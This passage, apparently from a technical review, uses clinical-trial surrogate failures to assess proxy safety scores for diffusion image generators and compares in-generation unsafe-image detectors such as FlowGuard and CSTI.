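Later trials suggested that the problem was not limited to these two drugs. The investigators then compared a third drug, moricizine, with placebo in 1,325 patients, and again stopped early because more patients died on the drug. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe a similar trial of d-sotalol, which blocks potassium channels, unlike the CAST drugs, which block sodium channels. In that trial, 5.0% of patients died on d-sotalol and 3.1% on placebo.

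### Patients the trial did not study

In *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) accept the result of CAST but argue that doctors have applied it too widely. Flecainide is still a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers, but for more than three decades doctors have largely withheld it from anyone with structural heart disease, a term that covers many kinds of scarred, thickened and weakened hearts. CAST enrolled a much narrower group. Nearly four in five patients had had their heart attack within the previous 30 days, only about one in five had an ejection fraction above 50%, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart.

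The evidence on other patients is mixed. In one study of 1,114 people with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease who took flecainide, 9.1% died within three years, compared with 19.3% of matched patients on a different class of drug. But in another study, patients with obstructed coronary arteries did much worse on drugs of flecainide's class than on sotalol, with a hazard ratio of 3.80. Neither study randomised patients, and doctors may have chosen flecainide for the healthier ones, which matching can only partly correct. Karakasis and colleagues call the newer evidence hypothesis-generating and do not think it should change practice yet.

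Their argument may support using flecainide in some patients, but it does not validate the surrogate, because the newer studies compare people on different drugs and do not test whether suppressing extra beats prevents deaths. For generative models too, a proxy's success or failure in one setting may not carry over to another. A detector that misses harm after one fine-tune may still work for a different kind of intervention, but the only way to tell is to measure the final outcome there too.

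### Better blood tests, more deaths

Cholesterol was a much better-supported surrogate than extra heartbeats, but it still misled the developers of torcetrapib. Trials of statins had linked improvements in cholesterol to fewer heart attacks and deaths. Torcetrapib belongs to another class of drugs, the CETP inhibitors. In the ILLUMINATE trial, adding it to a statin substantially raised HDL ("good") cholesterol and further lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol compared with the statin alone, but the investigators ended the trial early because torcetrapib increased mortality. Fleming and Powers suggest that it raised blood pressure by disturbing a hormone system, which no cholesterol test would detect. The developers had relied on evidence from statins for a drug with different side effects.

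The Normal Hematocrit Trial shows how badly a surrogate can mislead even when it correlates well with outcomes. In the trial, 1,233 patients with kidney failure received either a standard or a high dose of epoetin, a drug that stimulates the production of red blood cells. Patients with a higher haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) did better on both doses, and across the whole trial each additional 10 points was associated with about a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit, but it also increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, affecting 38 more patients. Fleming and Powers attribute this partly to blood clots.

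The surrogate predicted outcomes well in both groups, as the flags did in the invented fine-tuning example, so checking it within each group would not have exposed the problem.

### Slower tumours without longer lives

Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, which is the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. In the BOLERO-2 trial, the drug everolimus lengthened it by 6.5 months in one type of advanced breast cancer, but the trial did not show that patients lived longer. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* raises the possibility that dropouts distorted the result. If side effects drive out the frailest patients and those with the most aggressive tumours, the remaining patients will seem to progress more slowly even if the drug does nothing. In that case researchers measured S wrongly, whatever its link to Y. A filter that stops flagged images creates a similar gap, because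 anyone who later scores only the finished images misses many of the worst cases.

A trial can also miss a gain in survival because it is too small. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem, 2026) describes a liver cancer trial that compared two treatments delivered through the arteries. Tumours took a median of 26 months to progress after one and 6.8 months after the other, but survival did not improve. The trial had few patients, all at a single hospital, so it could have missed a real difference in survival.

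Comparing results across trials helps to distinguish a weak surrogate from a small sample. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming discuss 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system to attack tumours. The correlation between effects on progression-free survival and effects on overall survival was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.81. The upper end is below the 0.85 that IQWiG requires for a high correlation. DeMets and colleagues think that progression-free survival is insensitive to the longer-term effects of these drugs. If so, the surrogate could make a useful drug look ineffective, the opposite of the error in CAST.

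### A surrogate that held up

*Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* describes blood pressure as the closest medicine has to a gold-standard surrogate. As with extra heartbeats, the evidence began with large studies in which people with high blood pressure had more strokes and heart attacks. But in later randomised trials that measured both blood pressure and strokes, lowering blood pressure reduced strokes by about as much as the earlier studies had predicted. If high blood pressure were only a sign of poor health, lowering it should have prevented far fewer strokes.

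In June 2005, an FDA advisory committee saw a graph that plotted how far the treatment in each of these trials lowered systolic pressure against how much it changed the odds of a major cardiovascular event. Larger falls in pressure went with larger reductions in events. Fleming and Powers say that the validation drew on studies of 500,000 patients in total, partly because researchers examined several drug classes separately in case their side effects differed.

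Nobody could have drawn a useful graph of this kind for extra heartbeats before CAST, because the earlier trials were too small to show whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. The statin trials supplied points for a cholesterol graph, but there were no points for drugs in torcetrapib's class.

Even blood pressure is a good surrogate only for some outcomes. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, its effect on heart attacks and deaths less well, and its effect on heart failure poorly. Similarly, validating a score against nudity in finished images does not show that it works for violence.

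### Where the causal chain breaks

In 1996, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets set out the main causal patterns behind such failures, under the motto "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Fleming and Powers restate these patterns with examples from later trials.

Sometimes a surrogate predicts the outcome but is not on the causal path to it. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. The amount of virus in the mother's body affects both her cell count and the baby's risk of infection. A drug that boosted the count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would therefore not protect the baby.

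A treatment may also affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. A Swedish trial compared two whooping cough vaccines with a control. One reduced cases by 85% and the other by 58%, yet the less effective vaccine produced the better response on two leading antibody measures. The more effective vaccine probably worked better because of other immune responses, which those measures did not cover. Relying on a surrogate can also hide a benefit. In chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, interferon cut serious infections by 70% without any detectable effect on the body's ability to kill bacteria. The trial's designers had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main endpoint, which would have led them to reject an effective drug.

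A surrogate on the causal path to the outcome can still mislead if researchers measure it at the wrong time. Reteplase and alteplase dissolve the clots that cause heart attacks. In one trial, blood flow was fully restored 90 minutes after treatment began in 60% of patients on reteplase and 45% on alteplase. But in a later trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% died on reteplase and 7.22% on alteplase, a difference that chance could easily explain. The first trial had also measured blood flow at 30 minutes, when the figures were 27% for reteplase and 39% for alteplase. A score from a single denoising step has the same weakness if the ranking of two models changes from step to step.

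Finally, the treatment may affect the outcome through side effects that the surrogate does not measure. Fleming and Powers put CAST, torcetrapib and high-dose epoetin in this category. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate that is valid for one drug may not be valid for another in the same class, because side effects differ from drug to drug.

### The surrogate paradox

These patterns can make a surrogate useless, and in the worst cases they reverse its meaning. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox by three average causal effects. If higher values of S and Y are better, the paradox occurs when

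- the treatment raises S,
- raising S raises Y, and
- the treatment lowers Y.

The looser definition used earlier replaces the second condition with a mere association.

A simple linear model shows how all three conditions can hold at once. Suppose that the treatment raises patient i's surrogate by aᵢ, that each unit of the surrogate raises this patient's outcome by bᵢ, and that the treatment also changes the outcome by dᵢ through other routes. Writing averages with a bar,

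average effect on Y = ā · b̄ + Cov(a, b) + d̄

Someone who judges the treatment by the surrogate considers only ā · b̄, which is positive. The true effect is negative if either of the other terms is negative enough to outweigh that product.

The term d̄ is the direct effect, and harmful side effects make it negative. The invented fine-tune came close to a paradox for a similar reason, because the higher risk among unflagged outputs cancelled the benefit of having fewer flagged ones. If that risk had risen to 35% instead of 30%, the fine-tune would have made the model more harmful, with 80 + 315 = 395 harmful outputs, up from 350.

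The covariance is negative when the treatment raises S mainly in people for whom a higher S does not help. Suppose half the patients gain 4 units of S, and each unit lowers their Y by 1. The other half gain no S, although each unit would have raised their Y by 3. The treatment raises S by 2 on average, and a unit of S raises Y by 1 on average, so the predicted gain in Y is 2. But Y falls by 4 in the first half and does not change in the second, so it falls by 2 on average. A milder version could easily occur in an image generator. A fine-tune might lower a nudity detector's scores for beach photographs, where high scores were false alarms, and leave the scores for explicit images unchanged.

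Confounding matters because researchers have to estimate b̄. If a third factor, such as general health, raises both S and Y, patients with high S will do better even if S has no effect on Y. Any harmful side effect of the treatment is then enough to produce the paradox in its looser form. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* argues that direct effects, confounding and changes of treatment prompted by the surrogate are enough to explain why so many cancer surrogates predict survival among patients but fail across trials. Biological explanations may be true in particular cases, but the same data cannot prove them.

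### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, credit Wang and Taylor (2002) with three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Let m₀(s) be the average outcome among untreated patients whose surrogate equals s, and m₁(s) the same average among treated patients. The conditions are then:

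1. m₀(s) never falls as s rises.
2. For every value s, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated patients have a surrogate above s.
3. m₁(s) is at least as high as m₀(s) for every s.

The proof is short:

E[Y | Z=1] = E[m₁(S) | Z=1] ≥ E[m₀(S) | Z=1] ≥ E[m₀(S) | Z=0] = E[Y | Z=0]

Condition 3 gives the first inequality, and conditions 1 and 2 give the second. Treated patients must therefore do at least as well on average as untreated patients.

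In the fine-tune example, S = 1 means "not flagged" and Y = 1 means "harmless". Condition 1 holds because, in the original model, 95% of unflagged outputs were harmless and only 20% of flagged ones were. Condition 2 holds because the unflagged share rose from 60% to 90%. Condition 3 fails because only 70% of unflagged outputs were harmless after the fine-tune. A developer can check condition 1 with old labels and condition 2 with flags alone, but checking condition 3 requires labeling finished outputs from the new model, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

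The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation does not mean that the treatment does harm. Hsiao and Parast also point out that whether the conditions hold in a completed study is arguably irrelevant, because researchers who have measured Y there already know whether the paradox occurred. The question matters for the next study, in which researchers will measure only S. For that study, Hsiao and Parast estimate the probability that the treatment makes the outcome worse. They use earlier studies to fit an average curve relating S to Y in each treatment group and to estimate how much the curve varies between studies. They then simulate many possible curves for the new study, combine them with the surrogate values observed in it, and count how often the effect on Y is negative.

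This is more useful than a verdict of valid or invalid, because a developer can weigh a 2% risk differently from a 30% one. But the simulation can only reproduce the kinds of variation in the earlier studies, so an estimate based on statin trials could have made torcetrapib look safe.

### Questions for any proxy

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. They ask whether the treatment affects the outcome other than through the surrogate, whether something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, and whether the treatment changes the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* explains that answering "probably not" to all three justifies more confidence in the surrogate, although the answers are a matter of judgement. The table adapts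 these questions to a score that an evaluator computes before generation ends, and adds others based on the other clinical failures.

| Pattern | Question about the proxy |
|---|---|
| The surrogate is off the causal path | If an intervention changed only the features that the score measures, would the finished output be any safer? |
| The outcome has other paths | What kinds of harm could appear in the finished output without affecting the score? |
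| The treatment acts outside the surrogate | Could the intervention make outputs more harmful without changing their scores? |
| Confounding | Does the score respond to harm, or to a style or topic that usually accompanies it? |
| Effects fall on different individuals | Are the outputs whose scores improve the same ones for which a better score means less harm? |
| The timing is wrong | Would the comparison come out the same way at an earlier or later step? |
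| Cases drop out | Which generations stopped before anyone could measure the final outcome? |

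## What a half-finished diffusion sample reveals about the finished image

A classifier's score at step 20 can be wrong for two reasons. The classifier may misread an image whose outcome is already settled, or the outcome may still be undecided, so no classifier could predict it reliably. An evaluator can tell these apart by finishing the same half-finished image many times to see whether the outcome varies.

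### Restarting from a frozen state

In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) experimented on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They froze the noisy state xₜ partway through a run, resumed the sampler from it many times with fresh noise, and used a classifier to count how many of the finished images showed a given feature. Those images are samples from the completion distribution, p(x₀ | xₜ), which narrows from everything the model can generate at t = T to a single image at t = 0.

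If h(x₀) is 1 for a harmful image and 0 for a harmless one, the risk of a state is the share of its completions that are harmful:

r(xₜ) = P(h(x₀) = 1 | xₜ)

In one run that ended in a picture of a horse, the share of completions that showed a horse rose steeply between 35% and 50% of the way through (t = 650 to t = 500 of 1,000). By t = 500, almost every completion was a horse. In other examples, three different classifiers agreed on roughly when the rise happened.

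Georgiev and colleagues also restarted Stable Diffusion 2 from a picture of a woman on a chair, with 60 completions at each step. Features such as the colour of her blouse mostly appeared within short intervals too. Sixty completions can show a steep rise in how often a feature appears, but an estimate of 50% still has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Even if none of the 60 were harmful, the true risk could be as high as 5%. Each completion also has to run through all the remaining steps, so restarting is far too slow to replace a proxy, though it can be used to check one.

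The risk r(xₜ) limits how well any detector can do at step t. Suppose half the states at that step have a risk of 90% and the other half a risk of 10%. The best possible detector flags the first half, passes the second, and is still wrong about one image in ten. More training data would not lower that error rate, but running the detector at a later step might.

### Random and deterministic samplers

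Waiting helps because a random sampler's next step depends on the past only through the current state. Once an evaluator knows a later state xₛ (with s < t), the earlier state xₜ therefore adds nothing to the prediction of the finished image. Let I(Y; xₜ) be the mutual information, meaning how much knowledge of xₜ reduces uncertainty about Y. The information in the two states together breaks down in two ways:

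I(Y; xₛ, xₜ) = I(Y; xₛ) + I(Y; xₜ | xₛ) = I(Y; xₜ) + I(Y; xₛ | xₜ)

The term I(Y; xₜ | xₛ) is zero and I(Y; xₛ | xₜ) cannot be negative, so I(Y; xₜ) ≤ I(Y; xₛ), which is the data-processing inequality. Information about the final image therefore never decreases as t falls.

The inequality holds on average over many runs. In a single run, the risk can climb from 10% to 50%, which makes the outcome less certain. The inequality also applies to the whole state, while a detector reduces the state to one score. A detector that works well at step 20 may do worse at step 30 if its training data didn't include images with so little noise.

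Other samplers, such as the widely used DDIM, add no noise after the start, so the starting noise and the prompt fix the finished image. Restarting from a frozen state gives the same image every time, and r(xₜ) is 0 or 1 from the beginning. *From Seeds to Semantics* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that I(Y; xₜ) is then at its maximum at every step, so it cannot show when an outcome becomes predictable. Predictability depends on how much a classifier can infer about the outcome from the state.

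To measure this, they trained separate classifiers at several points along 100-step DDIM runs to predict the label of the finished image. From the starting noise alone, a classifier predicted whether a generated face would be smiling with 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers added ordinary noise to finished faces until they reached the same noise level, accuracy was 50%, so the extra information came from the sampler's fixed path from noise to image.

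For CIFAR-10, they also sorted the runs into ten groups by how confidently a classifier recognised the finished image. Randomly guessing a run's group would be right 10% of the time.

| Runs | Accuracy at the start | Halfway | On the finished image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confidently recognised tenth | 47% | 57% | 98% |
| Least confidently recognised tenth | 18% | 22% | 41% |

Halfway through, the label was certain in principle, yet the classifier got it wrong 43% of the time even in the easiest group. One reason is that noise still accounts for more than 90% of the variance after half the steps on the schedule Chen and colleagues used. In the hardest group, accuracy reaches only 41% on finished images because the labels themselves are doubtful. A safety filter has to deal with borderline images like these, and nobody knows which group a run belongs to until it ends.

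Researchers can still study when features settle in a deterministic sampler by adding randomness themselves. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) add noise to a finished image up to time t and then denoise it again. If the new images usually keep a feature, the feature can survive that much noise. But the noised image is generally not a state from the original run, so the method does not show what a detector could have picked up during that run. Li and Chen expect the method to show features settling somewhat later in generation than restarting would, because the added noise can itself change the feature.

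### Why the clean-image estimate can mislead

A much cheaper option is the clean-image estimate, which needs only one pass through the network. Averaging both sides of the forward-process formula over every combination of image and noise that could have produced this particular xₜ gives

xₜ = √aₜ · E[x₀ | xₜ] + √(1 − aₜ) · E[ε | xₜ]

A network that minimises squared error outputs the average noise E[ε | xₜ], written ε̂. Solving for the image gives

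x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ = E[x₀ | xₜ]

With a perfectly trained network and a random sampler, x̂₀ is the mean of the completion distribution. With a deterministic sampler, x̂₀ is still an average over many possible images, even though the sampler will produce only one of them.

Running a safety classifier f on the estimate of the finished image gives f(E[x₀ | xₜ]). The evaluator wants E[f(x₀) | xₜ], the average score over the finished images that xₜ could lead to. The two are equal at every xₜ if f is linear, but safety classifiers are not linear.

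Suppose an image is a single number, and a half-finished sample is equally likely to end at +1 or −1. An image is harmful if it lies more than 0.5 from zero, so both endings are harmful. The estimate averages the two endings, giving ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0, which looks safe even though the true risk is 100%. If instead only images within 0.5 of zero are harmful, the same estimate looks harmful even though the true risk is zero.

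The error also changes during the run. If the chance of ending at +1 is p, the estimate is 2p − 1. Under the first rule, the estimate counts as harmful only once p rises above 75% or falls below 25%. Anyone watching the score would then think that harm had just appeared, even though the risk had been 100% throughout and one harmful ending had only become more likely than the other.

In a real generator, the two completions might be explicit images in different poses that average to a harmless-looking blur. The error shrinks as the completions become more alike. A classifier trained on unfinished images, with labels from the finished ones, can avoid this error by learning that an estimate of 0 leads to harm, which a classifier built for finished images cannot learn. Georgiev and colleagues use the estimate in place of completions when they trace images to training data and suggest that a more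 accurate substitute could improve their results.

### When features settle

Li and Chen generated 250 pictures of cars with Stable Diffusion 2.1, then added different amounts of noise to them and denoised them. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether each feature had changed. The table lists their results beside those for the horse, although the experiments used different methods.

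| Feature | Interval in t | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| Background behind a car | 490 to 480 of 500 | 2–4% |
| Size of the car | 490 to 470 of 500 | 2–6% |
| Colour of the car | 470 to 450 of 500 | 6–10% |
| Horse (CIFAR-10 model) | 650 to 500 of 1,000 | 35–50% |

In a 50-step run, 4% is two steps. Agreement on the background fell by only 25% within its window, and agreement on size by only 15%, so the windows do not capture all of the change. In another test, on portraits of laboratory technicians, agreement on gender dropped from over 80% to about 50% as noising increased from 80 to 84 steps. If the total was 100 steps, as it appears to have been, gender would settle later than a car's colour.

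Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, explain the timing by comparing signal with noise. Suppose that the training images fall into two broad classes, such as pandas and seashores. The difference between the classes creates a large variance, Λ, along one direction in the data. In the noisy state this has shrunk to aₜ · Λ, while the noise has a variance of 1 − aₜ, which is close to 1 early in generation. Runs commit to a class at around the point where the two are equal:

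aₜ · Λ = 1

The researchers call this speciation. They tested the formula by restarting pairs of copies from the same state and recording how often both ended in the same class. In five sets of images, the rate of agreement rose from 50% to 100% around the predicted time. The predicted time is in the middle of this transition, so many samples could still end in either class when a detector placed there examines them. In the researchers' simplified model, two copies agree about 77.5% of the time at that point, the same rate as if every state had an 87% chance of ending in one class and a 13% chance of ending in the other.

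The formula also implies that a checkpoint may not carry over from a small model to a large one. For pandas and seashores, Λ was 3.05 at 16 × 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 × 32. Samples should therefore commit when aₜ reaches 33% for the smaller images but only 8% for the larger ones, which is earlier in the run.

Unsafe images are often rare, and they may not form one of the main classes in the data. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, prove a result that applies to any group of images, and to text models as well. Suppose that at some noise level the noised versions of the group hardly overlap with those of all other images. Formally, the total variation distance between them, which is 1 when there is no overlap, must be at least 1 − ε² (here ε is a small number, not the noise). If someone noises images from the group to that level and denoises them, the distribution of the results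 differs from the original group by at most

ε · (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the ratio of images outside the group to images inside it. If the two are equally common, the bound is about 1.7ε. If one image in 100 is unsafe, W is 99 and the bound is 71ε, so the same guarantee requires much less overlap. The bound may be loose, but there is a real effect behind it, because faint signs of a rare outcome do not outweigh long odds against it. In runs that end in a rare kind of harm, the outcome should stay open for longer.

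For two groups with equal spread, the theorem gives a window whose width does not depend on the number of pixels, but the window can still be wide. With ε = 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio can change several thousandfold between the point where the outcome is provably undecided and the point where it is provably settled. Actual transitions may be quicker.

*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) measures the remaining uncertainty about particular features in trained models by comparing how well the network predicts each denoising step with and without the relevant label or phrase. In Stable Diffusion 1.5's images of a wooden chair, blue walls and a black-and-white style settled early, while a window or a cat settled later. In a model trained on ImageNet, tiger sharks took shape at high noise levels and paintbrushes at much lower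 ones. The method treats each feature as equally likely to be present or absent, so it leaves out the delay that rarity would cause.

### What moves the windows

Ordinary settings can shift these windows. Handke and colleagues found that guidance, a standard technique for making images follow the prompt more closely, can make most classes settle earlier. Training also matters. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) compares two training methods by measuring how closely the clean-image estimate resembles the run's final image. In its example, where both methods started from the same noise, the new method gave a closer match at every step.

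Errors in the network also change when a sample commits to one alternative. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (Causin and Marta, 2026) shows that this shift depends mainly on the error's component along one critical direction, in which the alternatives begin to separate. In its tests on pictures of clothing, small networks failed to separate the classes at all, even though their overall error was small. A safety fine-tune might therefore change when a harmful feature settles while barely affecting the training loss. A detector fixed at step 20 would then have a different true positive rate before and after the fine-tune, so comparing flag rates would be misleading.

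Some designs change the order deliberately. *Semantics Lead the Way* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator with a semantic latent and a texture latent that denoises the semantic one first. *SeFi-Image* (2026) applies the design to a text-to-image model. A single step number cannot describe the state of such a model, because its two latents contain different amounts of noise. In Pan and colleagues' design, the final image comes only from the texture latent. A detector that used the cleaner semantic latent would get information about the subject early, but it could miss harm that arises in the texture.

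Similar transitions occur in other kinds of diffusion model. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same phases in models that work with discrete symbols. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that when a model generates two linked kinds of data, the link causes what the outputs share and how they differ to have separate commitment times.

The right point at which to check an unfinished image can depend on the task as much as the model. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) studied attention, the mechanism through which one part of a network's input influences another, in the FLUX image generators. When FLUX worked from text, the prompt had most of its influence in the first three steps. When it edited an existing picture, that picture remained influential for most of the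 run. A checkpoint that works for text prompts may therefore be too early for edits. However, the results are averages over only ten prompts, and attention is weaker evidence than a restart because it does not show how the image would have turned out.

### Choosing a checkpoint

With a random sampler, an evaluator can restart from states at several steps and look for the earliest step at which nearly every state has a risk close to 0 or 100%. Errors that remain at that step come from the detector, so a better one could remove them. The results for cars suggest that the broad composition of a Stable Diffusion image settles well before step 20 of 50. If so, a detector that misses an obviously unsafe scene at step 20 has probably misread it. With a deterministic sampler, every restart gives a risk of 0 or 100%, so the evaluator has to compare detection accuracy across steps on runs that the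 detector has not seen.

Recording a checkpoint as a noise level, aₜ, is safer than recording it as a step number, because samplers with different schedules reach the same noise level at different steps. The evaluator should also repeat the test after any change to the model, sampler or guidance setting.

Small details need to be checked later because the images with and without them are close together. A slur on a shop sign or an extremist symbol on an armband, for example, occupies few pixels. In Li and Chen's theory, the time at which alternatives separate depends on the logarithm of the distance between them. If two versions of a sign are ten times closer together than two different scenes, aₜ must be about 100 times larger for the signs to separate than for the scenes. None of these studies measured rendered text, and a prompt that spells out the words might settle them sooner by leaving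 fewer alternatives.

An early check is therefore better at blocking images than at approving them. If almost every completion from step 10 is explicit, the remaining 40 steps are unlikely to produce a harmless image. If almost none are, a service can let the run continue, but it still needs to check the finished image for details that appeared after step 10.

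## Detectors that stop unsafe images before they are finished

Several research groups have built detectors that block unsafe images partway through generation. FlowGuard (Yang et al., April 2026) turns the unfinished latent into a rough picture and classifies that picture. Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception, or CSTI (Li et al., October 2026), uses the generator's internal activations instead of a picture. Both detectors do well on individual generations, but the two groups measured different outcomes. Neither group tested whether its detector can show that a change to a generator made the generator safer.

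### FlowGuard

Generators differ in the size and layout of their latents, so a classifier trained on one generator's latents cannot run on another's. Yang and colleagues gave each generator its own small decoder and trained a single classifier on the pictures that the decoders produce. At each chosen step, FlowGuard works as follows:

1. It multiplies the latent z by a matrix and adds a constant, x̂ = Wz + b. The result is a picture 128 pixels across instead of 1,024. W and b are the values that bring x̂ closest, in squared error, to the output of the generator's full decoder.
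2. A Fourier transform splits the picture into coarse and fine patterns. FlowGuard deletes the fine ones and converts the rest back into a picture. Images have most of their content in the coarse patterns, while noise spreads over all of them, so this removes more noise than content.
3. The classifier scores the filtered picture, and generation stops if the score reaches the threshold at any of the chosen steps.

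Fitting W and b requires no safety labels, which makes it cheap to add a generator.

The researchers trained the classifier in four stages, beginning with nearly finished images and ending with steps 20 to 30. Without the staging, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49. Later latents contain more information about the finished image, but that classifier had not learned to use it. With staged training, F1 kept rising, to about 0.95.

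At step 20 of 50, counting from the start, the results were:

| Generator | In training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Yes | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Flux1 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Flux2 | Yes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-Image | No | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Z-Image | No | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
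| SDXL | No | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

FlowGuard transferred well to Qwen-Image and Z-Image but missed about a third of the unsafe images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 is surprising because Stable Diffusion 3 was in the training data.

One of the baselines, Falconsai, is a classifier for finished images and had not been trained on noisy sketches. On most generators its recall was 100%, and its accuracy and precision were the same, close to 50%. A classifier gets these scores when it flags every image. It then catches every unsafe image, and its accuracy and precision both equal the share of images that are unsafe, which was about half in most of these tests. Beating Falconsai therefore shows only that FlowGuard is better than flagging every image.

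A detector can get a fairly high F1 by flagging every image. If a share p of the images is unsafe, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), or 0.67 when p is one half. FlowGuard's F1 of 0.74 on SDXL is closer to 0.67 than to a perfect 1. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Falconsai's reported F1 was 0.73, almost the same as FlowGuard's, although FlowGuard classified about 80% of the images correctly and Falconsai about 58%.

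The reported figures for Flux2 are not entirely consistent. FlowGuard's precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 45% of the images were unsafe, while Falconsai's imply 55%. Falconsai may have passed every image, with "safe" counted as the positive class in its scores. In that case, its verdicts would be just as uninformative.

FlowGuard's false positive rate also varies by model. Calculated from precision and recall, it is about 8% on Stable Diffusion 3, 20% on PixArt and 28% on Qwen-Image. These rates are for a single check at step 20. In deployment, FlowGuard stops a run if any of several checks reaches the threshold, so three checks that each flag 8% of safe images would together flag between 8% and 24%.

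### CSTI

CSTI takes advantage of the way guidance works. At every step, the generator runs its network twice on the same latent, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two results. CSTI records activations from one layer, usually near the middle of the network, during both runs and subtracts them:

Dₜ = Hₜ(with prompt) − Hₜ(without prompt)

CSTI does this at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. Each layer has many channels, and each channel has a value at every position in the image. For each channel, CSTI computes the mean and root mean square of Dₜ over all positions. The root mean square measures the size of the differences even when positive and negative ones cancel out in the mean. CSTI compresses the results from all three steps into 128 numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds them up to get a risk score. Using the means alone lowered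 average detection from 94.5% to 86%.

Li and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each generator and each type of harm, using 144 examples of the harm and 256 benign examples. They used no adversarial prompts (prompts written to get past safeguards) for fitting, so the adversarial collections in their tests were new to the detector.

To set the threshold, they ran another 200 benign prompts. For a new score s, they calculate

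p_safe(s) = (1 + number of the 200 scores that are at least s) / 201

and stop generation if the result is 0.075 or less, which means that at most 14 of the 200 benign prompts scored as high. If new benign prompts come from the same distribution as those 200, this rule flags at most 7.5% of them on average. The full detector flagged 4.2%. But versions that used only one of the three steps flagged between 10% and 16%, well above the limit, which suggests that the new prompts differed from the calibration set. Even a guarantee with a valid proof can fail when the requests change.

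The main comparison used the 5% limit on false positives instead. The average detection rate ranged from 92.4% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 95.8% on Z-Image. CSTI had the best detection rate in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and prompt collection, though its rate fell to 78% on one collection of nudity prompts. A second test used benign prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. After the researchers adapted the detector with 200 such prompts, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

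The activations from step 5 alone were enough to detect 88% of nudity prompts and 85% of violence prompts. At that point the latent is still mostly noise, but the network has already received the whole prompt.

### Unsafe prompts and unsafe images

FlowGuard's labels describe finished images and CSTI's describe prompts, and the two kinds of label often disagree.

Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, generated ten images for each prompt with different random seeds to measure how often the images were unsafe. For I2P, a widely used collection of unsafe prompts from real users, only 32% of the images were unsafe, although 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. One suggestive prompt produced a harmless picture of hands with one seed and a sexual picture with another. A filter that checks only the prompt must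 give both pictures the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

The gap can be wider on newer generators. In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran I2P's pornographic prompts through five recent models, and between 3% and 16% of the images were pornographic.

Suppose a detector flags 945 of 1,000 unsafe prompts, which is about CSTI's average. If 320 of the 1,000 prompts lead to unsafe images, the detector catches between 83% of those images, if all 55 prompts it misses are among the 320, and 100%, if none are. If only 40 prompts lead to unsafe images, the detector could miss all of them, so the range is 0% to 100%. The true figure is probably near the top of the range, since the prompts that most reliably produce explicit images are presumably the easiest to recognise, but prompt labels cannot confirm this. Even with 320 unsafe images, at least 625 of the 945 flagged runs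 would have ended in a harmless image.

The same problem affects IGD (In-Generation Detection), an earlier detector that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) presented in *Seeing It Before It Happens*. IGD applies a small neural network to the generator's noise estimate at step 5 of 50 and averaged 92% accuracy. The researchers define the label by whether the image is unsafe, but they count every I2P prompt as unsafe and every caption from COCO, a set of ordinary photographs, as safe. The detector could therefore score well partly by recognizing the difference in style between image-generation prompts and photo captions.

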